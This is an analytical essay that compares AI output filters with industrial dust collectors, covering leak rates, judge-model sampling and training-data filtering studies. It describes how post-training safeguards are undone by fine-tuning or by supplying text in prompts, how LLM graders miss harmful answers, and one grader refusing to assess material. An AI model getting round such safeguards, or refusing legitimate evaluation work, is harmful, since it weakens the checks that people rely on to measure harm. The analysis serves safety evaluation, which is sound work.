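The harm from fine particles depends on how much of them people breathe. The World Health Organization's air quality guidelines (WHO, 2021) cite a combined analysis of 25 studies, in which deaths from all non-accidental causes rose by 8% (95% confidence interval 6 to 9%) for each extra 10 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air over the long term. That figure assumes a straight-line relationship between concentration and risk. The largest studies generally found that the relationship stays roughly straight down to very low concentrations, or is somewhat steeper there.

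Suppose a plant without a dust collector adds 2 micrograms per cubic metre to the air of a town where 1,000 people would otherwise die each year. If deaths rise in proportion to concentration, the plant causes about 16 extra deaths a year. A collector that cuts its contribution by 99% reduces this to 0.16, or about one death every six years. If deaths rise more steeply at low concentrations, somewhat more than 1% of the harm could remain. The example assumes the plant's dust is of average harmfulness, although WHO notes that harmfulness varies with a particle's size, composition and source.

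On this evidence, no amount of fine dust is clearly harmless, so the last few grams are worth catching. But one escaped gram does only a tiny fraction of the damage of a tonne. With single-leak harm, the first leak does all the damage and later leaks add none.

Calling a harm per-exposure assumes that the harm from text rises roughly in proportion to exposure, like the straight line for dust. This is a reasonable first guess for abuse, but ten abusive messages to one person may do more or less than ten times the harm of one.

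### When a leak does less damage

The case for treating some harms as single-leak harms is open to several replies.

Much dangerous knowledge is already public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that depends on a search tool for harmful facts probably adds little, because a person could use the tool directly. Public availability reduces the damage from each leak but not the chance of one, so the problem is smaller, but unlike with dust, the harm still does not fall in proportion to the share of answers blocked. The exception is public information that is hard to understand, where the model adds explanation. If each learner needs explanations suited to their own mistakes, one person's leaked conversation is of limited use to others, and blocking 99% of such help would prevent roughly 99% of the harm, as with dust.

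A partial leak may also fall short of what someone needs. Suppose that a weapon takes five separate pieces of information, that the 1,000 harmful answers include 200 about each piece, and that one group collects every answer that escapes. At a 1% miss rate, the group has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer about a given piece, and a 0.87^5, or about 49%, chance of getting all five. At a 0.1% miss rate, the chance of getting all five is only 0.02%. A filter ten times better therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 2,500, a far larger gain than the same improvement would bring in a dust collector. This argument holds only if the filter recognises each piece as harmful, which is doubtful when the pieces look innocent separately.

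Using a leaked recipe takes skill, materials and the wish to do harm. If one reader in 100,000 has all three and 100 people read the recipe, the chance that somebody uses it is 0.1%. While readers are few, this chance grows almost in proportion to their number, much as the harm from dust grows with the dose. But the developer cannot control how many people pass the recipe on, and if a million people read it, the chance is above 99.99%. The need for skill gives more protection when a novice needs continuing help, for example to work out why an experiment failed, because the filter then has a chance to block each further answer.

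Finally, delay has value even if a leak is certain in the end. If harmful answers arrive steadily at N a year, then

average wait for the first leak = 1 / (N × m) years

With 1,000 answers a year, the average wait for a miss is about five weeks at a 1% miss rate and ten years at 0.01%. Halving the miss rate doubles the average wait.

The value of that time depends on whether the danger expires. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once people have installed the fix. If that takes two weeks, only about 38 of the year's 1,000 answers fall within the dangerous period. The chance of a leak in that period is 32% at a 1% miss rate and 3.8% at 0.1%, so the risk falls almost in proportion to the miss rate, as dust emissions do. A recipe for a pathogen may still work in twenty years, so delaying its release helps only if vaccines or other defences improve in the meantime.

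Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, makes a similar argument about whole models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's view that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for instance in checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot says its latest model is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Three months is long enough to repair many software flaws, though probably not those in old systems that nobody maintains.

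### Weighing what escaped

A plant could calculate its emissions by subtracting the dust in the hopper from the dust that went in, but the result is unreliable when the collector works well. If 10 of 1,000 kilograms escape, a 1% error in weighing the incoming dust is as large as the amount that escaped.

Testers instead weigh a sample of the dust that got out. Richards describes the usual stack test as three one-hour runs. A probe draws gas from several points across the stack, at least 12 if the stack is more than two feet wide, and a filter removes the particles. The tester weighs these particles, adds the weight of the solids rinsed from the nozzle and probe, and uses the total gas flow to scale up the result. If each cubic metre of sampled gas contains 10 milligrams of dust and the stack carries 50 cubic metres a second, the plant emits half a gram a second, or 1.8 kilograms an hour.

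If the pump draws gas into the nozzle faster than the gas moves up the stack, it pulls in gas from the sides while many large particles fly straight past, so the measured emissions are too low. If it draws too slowly, they are too high. Testers therefore keep the speed at the nozzle within about 10% of the speed of the gas around it. But they don't have to decide which of the collected particles are harmful, and the balance that weighs the particles doesn't depend on the baghouse that missed them.

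The test needs a filter that catches what the baghouse let through. This is practical because the test filter handles only a tiny part of the gas. A developer can likewise run a slow, expensive judge on a small sample of the answers its filter released.

A sample tells us much less about text than about stack gas. A cubic metre of stack gas contains a huge number of particles, whereas harmful answers are rare and each is complete in itself. If 10 of a million released answers are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

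If the judge checks all million answers, and it flags 69% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 7 of the 10 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. People can read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but they won't see the 3 harmful answers that the judge missed.

The 69% comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who checked the language model that graded answers in their tests of seven safeguards. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's labels and judged 494 of them harmful. The grader had labelled 342 of those 494 as harmful, or 69%. It had also labelled as harmful 60 answers that the researcher considered harmless.

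These figures probably understate how well the grader does on ordinary answers. Of the 618 answers, the grader had given conflicting verdicts on 341 when asked five times, and had declined to judge another 197. Only 80 came from the answers on which its five verdicts agreed, and on those it matched the researcher 79% of the time. The human labels aren't perfect either, since the researcher gave the same verdict both times on only 93% of the answers labelled twice. Using the human labels where they existed raised the measured success of attacks by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. That increase is small compared with the difference between the guard model and no safeguard, but it matters when comparing the weaker safeguards with each other.

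Unlike a weighing scale, the grader can refuse to assess what it is given, because it is a language model and developers train these models to avoid harmful material. It refused to assess 240 of the 8,003 answers in the main tests, and a second grader from another company judged 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting these refusals as harmless answers would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

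Comparing the lists of two judges gives an estimate of how many harmful answers both missed. Suppose one judge finds 60 harmful answers, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second judge found two-thirds of the first judge's 60. If it also found two-thirds of all the harmful answers, there are 75, and since the two lists cover 70, both judges missed 5. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But the method assumes that the judges' misses are unrelated, and the language-model judges in Yang's tests shared many misses. With shared misses, the true total would be higher than 75, so the estimate would make the filter look better than it is.

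Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by sending in requests they know are harmful, as in most of the tests described so far. They then know roughly how much harm went in, though somebody still has to judge the answers that came out. When a single leak is enough to cause harm, such a test must be very large. About 3,000 harmful answers without a miss were enough to rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If the judge overlooks 31% of misses at random, the number rises to about 435,000. The result applies only to harmful answers like those in the test.

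### Cleaner fuel and cleaner training data

A plant can also avoid making the dust. Natural gas leaves almost no ash, so a boiler that switches from coal to gas leaves very little to catch. Slightly cleaner coal might hardly change emissions from a well-run baghouse, because the outlet concentration stays nearly constant anyway. Cleaner coal helps more when a bag tears or someone opens the bypass, because the escaping gas carries less dust.

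The AI counterpart is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection remains when people download the weights and run the model without the developer's output filters.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered the training data with an escalation cascade, in which a simple search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, and a small classifier then read the flagged documents. About 92% of the documents never reached the classifier, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Many of these were probably harmless, but a false alarm at this stage removes some training material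 rather than refusing someone an answer.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. When each possible answer was scored separately, so the models couldn't compare options, they did no better than chance. They didn't appear to do worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after the main training within several hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so computing power would not stop a determined group from going further. The researchers expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The fairly harmless collection they used, together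 with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous one might require rarer expertise.

Removing the documents did not stop the models from using information they were given. The filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this. None of the combinations the team tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

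Filtering training data also seems to do little about harmful tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with anything. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. If that is right, filtering training data works best against dangerous recipes, which output filters have the most trouble with because one leak can do all the harm. Abusive text does harm each time someone sees it, so an output filter that catches 99% of it is already valuable.

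This evidence is limited because the models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions tested background knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

Moonshot tried a similar approach on a far larger model and got a much smaller effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Maier explains that the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control and run code of its choice.

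A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved most of the tasks. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the new training added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed.

Timing may explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, and the company removed material only from the later stages, so the model kept whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking may also be harder to remove than facts about viruses. Maier notes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came with broad training in programming. Moonshot kept the general programming tasks, and a model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of what it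 needs to exploit one. Nobody can tell from these scores which explanation matters more. Training a model from the start without the security material would help to answer that.

The removal may still have had some value. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut version would have raised the best of these open scores by about 5 points, but the released version did not raise it. However, anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model on it. Constantin also points out that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.
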